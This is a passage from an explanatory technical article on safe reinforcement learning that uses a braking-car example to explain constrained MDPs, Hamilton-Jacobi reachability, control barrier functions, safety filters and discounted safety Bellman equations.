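# Learning safety properties in reinforcement learning, with and without learned dynamics models

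## What do safety, dynamics models and "model-free" mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, for example the control program of a robot or a car, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain situations, such as a collision, either once it has finished learning or from the first trial. Some methods do this using an explicit description of how the world responds to actions, which an engineer writes or the agent learns. Others, called model-free, are usually said to need no such description and to learn from experience alone which situations are dangerous.

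The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: states, actions, a transition function, a reward and a discount factor. For a car driving towards a wall, the state could be the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, and the action is how hard the car brakes. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, if the car coasts for one second at 20 m/s, it ends up 20 metres closer to the wall. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The reward r(s, a) is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the discount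 factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value function gives the discounted total reward to expect from a state onwards under that policy. The Q-function gives the same total for a state and a first action, with the policy taking over afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

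Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Someone who knows P can solve the equation by starting with any guess for Q and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, since each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The best action in each state is then the one with the highest Q.

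Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds the same function without P. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in s′, and changes one number:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is a learning rate. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, coasts for a second and receives a reward of 1. The stored value for that state and action was 5, the best stored value at the new state (40 metres, 20 m/s) is 8, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 8) = 5.32. The update uses the one next state that occurred instead of summing over all possible next states. Over many visits, the frequencies of the sampled next states approach the right probabilities. The algorithm can discard each transition after the update, and it never stores the fact that a second of coasting covers 20 metres.

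### What makes an algorithm model-free

The common intuition is that a model-based algorithm first estimates the dynamics and then plans with the estimate, while a model-free one learns values or policies directly. Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found it hard to turn that intuition into a firm rule, so they used memory to define the term. They call an algorithm model-free if the space it needs always grows more slowly than S²A, the size of a full transition table for S states and A actions. Chen and colleagues follow the same convention.

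The difference is large even for the car. With 100 distances and 50 speeds, there are 5,000 states. With 5 braking levels to choose from in each state, a Q-table has 25,000 entries, and a full table of transition probabilities has 125 million.

This definition fits finite tables but fits less well when neural networks replace them. Many neural-network versions of Q-learning also keep a large store of past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. For these versions, "model-free" in practice means that the algorithm neither stores nor estimates a model of the dynamics that it could query.

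Either way, "model-free" describes what the algorithm keeps, not where its data comes from. The first version of Q-learning that Chen and colleagues analyse updates every state-action pair at once, drawing a fresh next state for each pair from a simulator. It is model-free even though it needs a program that reproduces the dynamics. Other versions need no simulator. Strehl and Li's variant learns from a single unbroken stream of experience, and Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions comes close to the best model-based results without a simulator.

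With a simulator, plain Q-learning needs on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the best model-based method to reach the same accuracy. At γ = 0.99 that is a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithms. Chen and colleagues show that the algorithm itself requires this many samples under the standard learning-rate schedules. They also prove that a model-based method can evaluate a fixed policy with a number of samples that grows only in proportion to the number of states, S, although the transition matrix has about S² unknowns. A model can therefore give accurate values even when it is too crude to represent the dynamics faithfully. This result is about average reward, and whether it carries over to rare and irreversible failures is a much harder question.

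### Four things called a model

Confusion about model-free safety often comes from the word "model" itself, which covers at least four things.

| Kind of model | For the car | What one can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written equations | The laws of motion, with the strength of the brakes filled in | Derive facts about all states at once |
| Simulator | A program that returns the next distance and speed for any state and braking level | Query any state, one outcome at a time |
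| Network learned from data | A network that predicts the next state, or the next camera image, after training on recorded drives | Make the same queries, with errors that depend on the recordings |
| Knowledge implicit in a policy | A policy that starts to brake at the right distance for every speed | Infer the dynamics from its behaviour, if at all |

The first three rows match the white-box, black-box and learned dynamics categories in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023). All three are dynamics models in the sense that one can query them for the outcome of an action. White-box equations are the most useful for proofs, but the survey notes that they are rarely available outside controlled settings with known physics. A world model is a learned dynamics model that predicts in a compressed internal form, often from images.

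The fourth row differs from the others because the knowledge of the dynamics is implicit in the policy. If a policy always brakes at the last safe moment, an observer can infer the strength of the brakes from its behavior, even though the program doesn't store that number explicitly. An algorithm can be model-free by the memory definition and still train in a simulator and produce a policy with implicit knowledge of the dynamics. A later section covers how much information such methods get from their simulators.

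### The braking car

A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If the car's maximum braking rate is 5 m/s², its shortest stopping distance is v²/10 metres, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s.

The failure set, the states that the car must never enter, consists of all states with d below zero, so a car that halts exactly at the wall has not crashed. A car at 30 metres and 20 m/s is not in the failure set, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Even with the brakes fully on from this moment, it reaches the wall two seconds later, still doing 10 m/s. A safety check that looks one step ahead doesn't help. With steps of a tenth of a second, it would find no collision for about twenty steps, and by the time it found one, it would be too late to prevent it.

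So whether a state is safe depends on what happens next, which depends on the dynamics. On ice, with braking of only 2 m/s², the same car needs 100 metres to stop, so 60 metres, which was comfortable on a dry road, is too short. With better brakes, at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres and the state at 30 metres is safe. The failure set is the same in all these cases because the wall has not moved, but the set of states from which the car can still avoid the wall forever has changed a great deal. Control theory defines that set precisely and has ways to compute it.

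Zhao and colleagues describe collision avoidance as a constraint that depends only on the current state. That is true of checking whether a car is in a collision, but a driver has to know whether some way of braking will avoid collisions from now on, which doesn't depend only on the current state.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that this problem doesn't arise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional algorithms rely on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. This assumption is false for a car that can be wrecked. According to the survey, Moldovan and Abbeel dropped it in 2012, in an algorithm that requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state.

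### Limits on average cost and limits at every step

The most popular way to write safety into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost to each step alongside the reward. In the finite-episode form that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, a policy π is acceptable if its expected total cost per episode, C(π), is at most a threshold κ. Among the acceptable policies, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected reward J(π). The usual tool is the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

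maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0:  J(π) − λ · (C(π) − κ)

The multiplier λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above κ, to discourage costly behaviour, and lowers it towards zero when the average falls below κ. For any fixed λ, the task is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, rewards and costs add up inside one value function. None of this requires a dynamics model, since the agent can estimate C(π) by running episodes and averaging their costs.

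The constraint's weakness is that it limits only the average cost. If a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and κ is 0.01, then a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred just satisfies the constraint. Over 10,000 episodes, it will crash about 100 times. If braking later earns more reward, optimisation will tend towards this crash rate, because crashing less often would reduce the reward.

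Many formulations also discount the cost, which makes the limit even looser. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the cost. A policy that crashes at that step in 7% of its episodes has an expected discounted cost of about 0.009, so it still meets the limit.

The expected total cost also doesn't determine the probability of failure. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step in the failure set. One drone flies into a building in 1% of its episodes and lies there for the remaining 100 steps. Another clips the edge of a forbidden zone for a single step in every episode. Both have an expected total cost of 1, but the first fails in 1% of episodes and the second in all of them. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A low enough cost threshold therefore guarantees a low failure probability,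 but it may rule out acceptable policies.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure by requiring the whole episode to stay out of the failure set with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues found that most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions instead of solving the constrained problem itself. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) addresses it directly with a model-free method, which scores each complete episode as safe or unsafe and uses those scores to estimate how a change in the policy would change the probability of staying safe. The car may still crash under such a constraint, but the designer sets the maximum probability, δ.

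A state-wise constraint allows no such trade-off between episodes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this constraint as h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every time t, where h(xₜ) is positive exactly when the state xₜ is unsafe. For the car, h is −d. One crash in 10,000 trips breaks the constraint. With random disturbances, the constraint has to hold with probability one, and if a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, perhaps no policy meets it.

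Setting κ to zero makes the two formulations mathematically equivalent, because when costs are never negative, an average of zero means that no cost ever occurs, apart from events of probability zero. In practice, however, Zhao and colleagues report findings by He and co-workers that standard methods, including the Lagrangian, fail to reach zero violations even with a threshold of zero. He and co-workers traced much of the trouble to the cost function, and found that an automatic search for better cost functions produced agents with no violations after training. The car example suggests why the choice of cost function matters. A cost that occurs only at the wall is zero both at 30 metres, where the car can no longer avoid a crash, and at 45 metres, where braking would still help.

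Another response, described in Zhao and colleagues' survey, is to replace the single λ with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. This comes closer to the state-wise requirement, but it still has trouble with states from which no policy can satisfy the constraint, such as 30 metres at 20 m/s. Nothing stops the multiplier from growing without limit in these states, so the method works properly only if it has a way to identify them.

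### Safety of the final policy and safety during training

Learning produces a sequence of policies, and a safety constraint can apply to only the final policy or to all of them. Zhao and colleagues call these safety after convergence and safety during training. For example, a self-driving car that never crashes once it is on sale may have crashed thousands of times in development, which does no harm if those crashes happened in simulation.

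The two differ greatly for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the dynamics and has to learn on the real road. For example, Strehl and Li's Delayed Q-learning algorithm starts by giving every action in every state the highest possible value. It always takes the action with the highest current value, and revises a value only after trying that action in that state a set number of times, m. An action that leads straight into the wall therefore keeps the highest possible value until the car has hit the wall m times that way. This optimism makes the agent explore, and the proof that the algorithm is efficient depends on it.

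The efficiency measure also fails to capture the damage. Strehl and Li count the time steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best policy from its current state. If the agent wrecks its car and can never move again, every policy is equally good from then on, so the count stops rising. An agent that destroys its only car in the first minute can therefore score very well. The result of Jin and colleagues applies to episodic tasks, where each episode starts afresh with a working car.

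Zhao and colleagues divide methods that aim for safety during training into two groups. Some fix in advance a set of policies guaranteed to be safe and push the agent back whenever it leaves the set, which requires a lot of prior knowledge about the environment. Others start from one policy known to be safe and widen the permitted range only when the data confirm that the next step is also safe. These need less prior knowledge but explore more cautiously. Methods that require safety only at the end of training can explore freely, including in dangerous states, and often earn more reward as a result.

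A guarantee can also cover training while limiting only the probability of failure. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with high probability every later policy satisfies it to within a margin. This margin consists of the bias in the estimates and a sampling error that shrinks as the agent runs more episodes per update. Their formula requires well over 200,000 episodes per update to keep the sampling error in the estimated failure probability within one percentage point over 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence overall. If the constraint permitted crashes in 1% of episodes, a policy at that limit would crash more than 2,000 times while collecting the data for one update. In their experiments, which do not meet all the assumptions of the proof, they trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without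 further learning.

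## What do reachability and invariance tell us about which states are safe?

When an engineer knows the dynamics exactly, as with the braking car on a dry road, they can calculate which states are safe. Control theory has two main ways to do this. Reachability analysis computes, for every state, how close the system must come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible. Barrier functions replace that computation with an inequality that an engineer can check one state at a time.

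In continuous time, the dynamics are ds/dt = f(s, a), where f gives the rate at which the state changes. For the car, with state (d, v), the action a is now the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes and can't go below −5 m/s². The car never reverses. The distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed v changes at rate a, so f(s, a) = (−v, a).

### Invariant sets

A set of states is forward invariant under a policy if every path that starts in the set stays in it forever. A set is control invariant if, from every state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the system inside. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) base their account of safety on these two definitions in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

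The set of states outside the failure set (d ≥ 0) is not control invariant for the car, because a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s cannot stop in time. The set of parked states (v = 0 and d ≥ 0) is control invariant, but a car confined to it can't drive. The set d ≥ v²/6 is also control invariant, since braking at 3 m/s² is enough to stay in it.

The safe set is the largest control invariant set outside the failure set. A largest one always exists because the union of all such sets is also control invariant. Each state in the union can keep using the actions that worked in its original set. This largest set contains exactly the states from which some policy avoids failure forever, because the states along any path that never fails form a control invariant set. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) calls this set the viability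 kernel. For the car, it is the set of states where d ≥ v²/10.

Checking invariance from the definition would mean following every path forever. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that it is enough to look at the boundary of the set. His paper was in German, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, put it into English. The condition is that at every boundary point, the direction of motion must point into the set or run along its edge. If the set consists of the states where a smooth function h is non-negative, the condition for a fixed policy is:

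dh/dt = ∇h(s) · f(s) ≥ 0 wherever h(s) = 0

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, the list of its slopes along each coordinate of the state space, and f(s) is the state's rate of change under that policy. When actions can be chosen, each boundary state must have at least one action a with ∇h(s) · f(s, a) ≥ 0.

For the car, h = d fails the test because at the wall dh/dt = −v, which is negative for any moving car, however hard it brakes. With h = d − v²/10, the rate is dh/dt = −v − (v/5)·a = −v(1 + a/5). Full braking makes this zero, and anything less makes it negative. The set where h ≥ 0 is therefore control invariant, and full braking is the only acceptable action for a moving car on its boundary.

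The theorem also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. The function h = d³ describes the same set as h = d, but its slope at the wall is zero. This makes dh/dt = 0 at the wall at any speed, so the inequality holds there even if the car is driving through the wall.

### The safety value function

Nagumo's condition can confirm that a proposed set is invariant, but it doesn't find the largest one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does. It turns the yes-or-no question of whether the system can avoid failure into a question about a number, the safety margin g(s). For the car, g is the distance d. The safety value function is the worst margin that the system will meet if it acts as safely as possible, here in the notation of *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that work across different robots, with g for the margin:

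V(s) = sup over policies π of inf over times t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ)

"Sup" and "inf" are the largest and smallest values, or the limits the values approach when no largest or smallest exists. The safest policy for the car is to brake fully until it stops, and the worst margin is the distance left to the wall when it does. With maximum braking rate b, this is V = d − v²/(2b), or d − v²/10 for b = 5 m/s². A car 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has V = 10, so it can stop 10 metres before the wall. At 30 metres and the same speed, V = −10, so the car needs 10 more metres to stop.

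In discrete time, where f(s, a) stands for the next state instead of a rate of change, V satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation for rewards. The worst margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the worst margin from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller. The agent can't change the margin now, so it should choose the action that leads to the best next state:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

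This equation keeps only the minimum margin, whereas the reward equation adds up discounted rewards. If the car starts at 50 metres and 20 m/s, one second of full braking takes it to 32.5 metres and 15 m/s, where V is 32.5 − 22.5 = 10. One second of coasting takes it to 30 metres at 20 m/s, where V is −10. Braking gives the higher value, 10. This is smaller than the current margin of 50, so V at the starting state is also 10, which matches the formula for V.

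Someone who knows f can compute V by starting with V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k passes, the result is the worst margin over the next k steps. With steps of one second and a starting speed of 20 m/s, the passes give:

| Passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at 50 m | 50 | 32.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Value at 30 m | 30 | 12.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 | −10 |

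The value for the car at 30 metres turns negative only on the third pass, because the car takes two seconds to reach the wall under full braking. Neither value changes after the fourth pass, because by then the car has either stopped or would have stopped if the wall had not been there.

The starting point matters because the equation has more than one solution. For example, a function equal to −1,000 everywhere satisfies it if no margin is lower than −1,000. Working down from g leads to the largest solution, which is the correct one. A discounted version of the equation has only one solution, which is the main reason methods for learning V from experience use it.

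In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation with a minimum in it. Wang and colleagues give the version for a finite time horizon. Once V has stopped changing as the horizon grows, what remains is:

min{ g(s) − V(s), max over a of ∇V(s) · f(s, a) } = 0

The first term keeps V from exceeding the current margin. If V is below the current margin, the second term must be zero, so the best action can hold V steady but can't raise it. For the car, the second term is the largest value of −v(1 + a/5), which is zero at a = −5. The maximising action is also the safest action in that state, so solving the equation produces a safety policy along with the safe set. V often has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist, so mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution called the viscosity solution.

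### Why the boundary lies at zero

If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually makes the margin negative and so enters the failure set. If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the margin positive forever. V is continuous, so the boundary between the two regions lies where V = 0. For the car, this is the curve d = v²/10, where the distance to the wall equals the shortest stopping distance.

Other levels of V are useful as buffers. Since the safest policy never lets V fall, the states with V ≥ 10 also form a control invariant set, and a cautious designer can keep the car in that set instead. Which states are in that set depends on the choice of margin, though. With g = d³, the car at 50 metres would have V = 1,000 instead of 10, but V would still be zero on the same curve.

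### Wind, slopes and other drivers

Real systems also face influences that the agent doesn't control. Reachability analysis handles them by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbance w, within known limits, to make the outcome as bad as possible:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }

Suppose a slope or a tailwind can add up to 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration. In the worst case, the car then brakes at only 4 m/s², and V becomes d − v²/8. The state at 50 metres and 20 m/s, which had 10 metres to spare, now has V = 0.

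The order of max and min gives the opponent the advantage of picking w after seeing a. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the opponent may react to what the controller is doing now but not to what it will do later. Wind doesn't react to the controller, but one of the possible gusts will be the worst for the chosen action, and the guarantee has to cover that gust. In the paper's example of two aircraft, the failure set contains the states where the planes are within five miles of each other, and the second pilot acts as the disturbance. The analysis finds every state from which the second pilot could force a loss of separation. These states form the backward reachable tube, and the safe set is everything outside it.

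Planning for the worst case can be very conservative. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists this among the method's main problems and suggests probabilistic models as a more reasonable setting in many cases. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one such formulation, in which the equation averages V over random next states for each action and disturbance. With this average, a positive V no longer rules out failure. If an action leads to a state with V = 30 nine times out of ten and to a state with V = −10 otherwise, the average is 26, but one time in ten the system can no longer avoid failure.

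With an opponent in the game, the meaning of V = 0 also becomes less clear. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the value is strictly positive, the controller can answer every strategy of the disturbance, and if it is strictly negative, some strategy of the disturbance defeats every control. The result does not cover a value of zero. Many papers have made claims about that case, and *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) found errors in some of the standard theorems.

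In one of their counterexamples, a vehicle moves steadily towards a single-point obstacle. The controller can push sideways with any strength up to 1, while the disturbance must always push at full strength, either left or right. By alternating quickly, the disturbance can bring the vehicle arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so V = 0. But the controller can always prevent contact by waiting for any tiny drift to one side and then pushing the same way. The standard theorem wrongly classed this starting state as unsafe. Under the corrected theorem, states with V = 0 are unsafe if touching the obstacle counts as failure and the disturbance can also produce every effect between its extremes. The researchers don't think this should worry practitioners, and a filter with a small buffer avoids the question.

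### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

Computing V means solving an equation over the whole state space. The other approach is to propose a function and check that it has the right properties. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, researchers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, apparently rediscovering Nagumo's theorem.

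A barrier certificate applies to a system whose policy is already fixed. It is a function B that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the failure set, and never increases along any path. These conditions prove, without simulating any paths, that no path that starts where B is at most zero can reach the failure set. For a car that always brakes fully, B = v²/10 − d is a certificate for every start with d ≥ v²/10, because B stays constant while the car brakes.

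If we extend this to a car with a choice of actions by requiring an action with dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, where h = −B, the condition is far too strict. It prevents h from ever decreasing, when h only needs to stay at or above zero. Since dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5), a moving car can satisfy the condition only by braking fully, even when it is a kilometre from the wall.

A control barrier function, in the form that Ames and colleagues helped to develop, has a weaker condition. In every state there must be an action for which

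dh/dt = ∇h(s) · f(s, a) ≥ −α · h(s)

The general definition allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of α · h, but a constant rate α is the usual choice. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of decrease, and at the boundary the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition. If the inequality always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

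Take h = V = d − v²/10 for the car, with α = 1 per second. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, h is 10 and the condition is −20(1 + a/5) ≥ −10, which means a ≤ −2.5 m/s². The car must brake at half strength or more. At other distances and the same speed, the limits are:

| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | +5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 | −3.75 m/s² |
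| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the condition keeps the set forward invariant. Conversely, they prove that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded set {h ≥ 0} invariant, and the gradient of h isn't zero on the boundary, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some increasing function of h. So checking for a barrier function doesn't exclude any safe set of this kind.

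Another advantage they name is that the controller steers the system back if noise or a model error pushes it slightly out of the set, because h is then negative and the condition requires it to rise. This helps only if the set is smaller than the full safe set, which leaves a buffer for errors. Outside the full safe set, by definition, no policy can avoid failure, so the system can't return without failing first. For the car, the condition at h = −4 and 20 m/s would require braking at 6 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver.

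### Two safety filters

A safety filter sits between the machine and a task policy, which may not account for safety. Wang and colleagues break the filter down into a fallback policy that keeps the system in a safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for what to do when the monitor rejects one. A system that starts in the safe set stays there if the filter replaces every rejected action.

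One kind of filter switches. It passes on the task policy's actions while V is above zero and hands control to the safety policy when V reaches zero. The other kind makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. At every moment it solves:

minimise (a − a_task)² over the available actions a, subject to ∇h(s) · f(s, a) ≥ −α · h(s)

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as acceleration does for the car, this is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. For the car, the solution is the task policy's acceleration or the highest permitted one, whichever is lower.

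Suppose the task policy holds a speed of 20 m/s. With the switching filter, the car cruises until it is 40 metres from the wall, then brakes as hard as it can and stops at the wall. With the smallest correction and α = 1, the filter first intervenes at 60 metres. Braking starts gently and builds towards the maximum without reaching it, as the car slowly approaches the wall. The filter first intervenes at 44 metres when α = 5, close to the switching filter's 40, and at 240 metres when α = 0.1. A designer can therefore choose a smaller α for smoother braking or a larger α for less interference with the task.

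The switching filter interferes as little as possible in principle, but its corrections are abrupt and can repeat. If a filter assumes the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s² and they actually achieve 5, V rises as soon as the car brakes. The filter then returns control to the task policy, which drives toward the wall again until V returns to zero, so the car alternates between cruising and full braking. Partly to reduce this chattering, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches by computing a barrier function through reachability. The method multiplies the margin at time t by e^(γt) before taking the minimum, so a margin that shrinks at a rate of at most γ doesn't count as a loss. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so the result has the same safe set as V, and it satisfies the barrier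 condition with rate γ wherever its gradient exists.

Both filters also need some slack because they check the state only at intervals. A car coasting at 20 m/s loses 2 metres of V between checks if the switching filter checks ten times a second, so the filter has to act when V falls below 2, not when it reaches zero. Both filters also rely on f. The switching filter uses it to compute V in advance, and the correcting filter uses it again at every step to compute how fast h will change. If f still includes braking of 5 m/s² when the car is on ice, a filter would treat some states as safe even though the car can't stop in time.

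### Why hand-designed barriers are often conservative

V has a simple formula for the car, but for most systems an engineer has to guess a barrier function, and the guess can rule out safe states or allow unsafe ones. A natural candidate for the car is a time gap, h = d − τv, which keeps the car at least τ seconds from the wall at its current speed. Ames and colleagues use a function of this form for following another vehicle. With a fixed wall and τ = 2, the function requires 10 metres at 5 m/s, although the car can stop in 2.5. At 30 m/s it requires only 60 metres, although the car needs 90 to stop.

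The second error is the dangerous one, and it occurs because braking is limited. On the boundary of this candidate at 30 m/s, the barrier condition requires braking at 15 m/s², three times what the brakes can deliver. With τ = 6 the condition is feasible up to 30 m/s, but the car must then keep 60 metres away at 10 m/s, six times its stopping distance. A simple formula that is safe at the highest speed will usually require more distance than necessary at lower speeds. Tonkens and Herbert show the same pattern in a candidate that is too cautious at low speeds and unsafe at high ones.

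Computer searches for barrier functions have a similar limitation. Ames and colleagues describe a method that searches for a polynomial barrier function h whose conditions a solver can verify. The method can only find sets whose boundaries a polynomial of the chosen degree can describe, and it has to alternate between solving different parts of the problem because the full problem is too hard for the solver.

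Another option is to define h as the smallest margin the system would have while carrying out a backup manoeuvre. A better backup enlarges the set of states that the filter treats as safe. For the car, full braking gives exactly V, but comfortable braking at 3 m/s² gives h = d − v²/6. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, h is then about −17, so the filter treats a safe state as unsafe.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which compares three such methods, points out that even a good backup can make a filter too cautious. Suppose that the car is 38 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and is about to take an exit 10 metres ahead. The task policy is safe, but the braking backup needs 40 metres to stop. One of the methods, Model Predictive Shielding, checks whether the backup would still work after one more control step of the task policy. It would not, so the filter overrides the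 task policy. Another method, gatekeeper, simulates the task policy for longer and searches for the latest moment at which the backup would work. It finds one after the exit, so it does not override the task policy. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the task policy to continue in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, and possibly in more.

Tonkens and Herbert use reachability to repair a flawed candidate barrier function. They start the repeated calculation of V from the candidate instead of from the margin g, and the calculation ends with a valid barrier function. Each pass gives a function at least as safe as the one before, so a system could use the intermediate results before the calculation finishes. But the method needs a grid over the state space, so they typically apply it to models with at most six state variables.

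### The curse of dimensionality

The usual way to compute V numerically is to store its value at every point of a grid. With N points along each of n state variables, the grid has Nⁿ points. At 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, storage alone grows as follows:

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking car | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | Relative position and heading of two aircraft | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
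| 5 | Car on a race track, with position, heading, speed and turn rate | 10¹⁰ | 40 gigabytes |
| 6 | Drone moving in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | Drone with full position, orientation and their rates of change | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. In 2024, Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for grid methods at six state variables.

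Faster hardware has sped up reachability computations more than it has increased the number of state variables they can handle. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot is moving. This helps when the wind, the obstacles or the dynamics change, since a set computed in advance may then be wrong. For a pursuit problem with four state variables, the solver takes 16 milliseconds on a grid with 31 points per variable, or about 920,000 in total. With 51 points per variable, the grid has about seven times as many points, but the solver takes 0.22 seconds, more than 13 times as long, partly because finer grids also need shorter time steps. Even 51 points is coarse, since neighbouring points are 2 metres apart over a 100-metre range. Weekly and Bayen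 acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and they recommend other methods for more than four.

One alternative is to split the system into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe decompositions that produced reachable sets for a drone model with ten state variables. The split is exact for some systems. For others, the analysis treats the influence of one part on another as a worst-case disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be. Another alternative is to replace the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation for V. The network is quick to query at any state, but Weekly and Bayen note that its outputs are harder to certify. These methods reduce computation, but Ganai and colleagues observe that many of them still require a dynamics model, either to generate samples or to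 compute gradients.

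## How can a safety value function be learned from experience alone?

Grid methods find V by computing where each action would lead from every state. An agent without a dynamics model can't do that. It has only records of its own steps, each containing the state s, its margin g(s), the action a and the next state s′. Q-learning uses such records to estimate future reward, so it is a natural method to try for safety too. It works after one change to the equation for V, but that change also shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe states so that some unsafe states are classified as safe.

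### Why ordinary Q-learning does not fit

Q-learning adds up rewards, whereas the safety value is a minimum over time. Suppose an engineer uses the margin as the reward. A car that passes through margins of 50, 30, 10 and −10 metres crashes but collects 80 in total, while a car that stays 5 metres from a wall for four steps collects only 20, so the learner would prefer the crash. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, observed that reinforcement learning had in practice been restricted to payoffs that add up over time, which made it unsuitable for reasoning about safety.

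If V is learned directly from its equation, V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}, the updates don't always remove errors, because the equation has more than one solution. For a car parked 10 metres from the wall, the best action is to stay parked, so the next state is the same state and the equation becomes V = min{10, V}. Every number up to 10 satisfies it. If a neural network starts with −3 for this state, each update returns −3, and the agent keeps treating the parked car as unable to avoid a crash. Grid methods avoid this by starting from V = g, but a network starts with arbitrary values and makes new errors throughout training.

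The reward equation doesn't have this problem because each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Such an update, called a contraction, has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Fisac and colleagues restored the contraction by mixing in the current margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

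*λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends, which happens with probability 1 − γ, the outcome is the current margin. If it continues, the outcome is the usual minimum of the current margin and the best later value. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original V.

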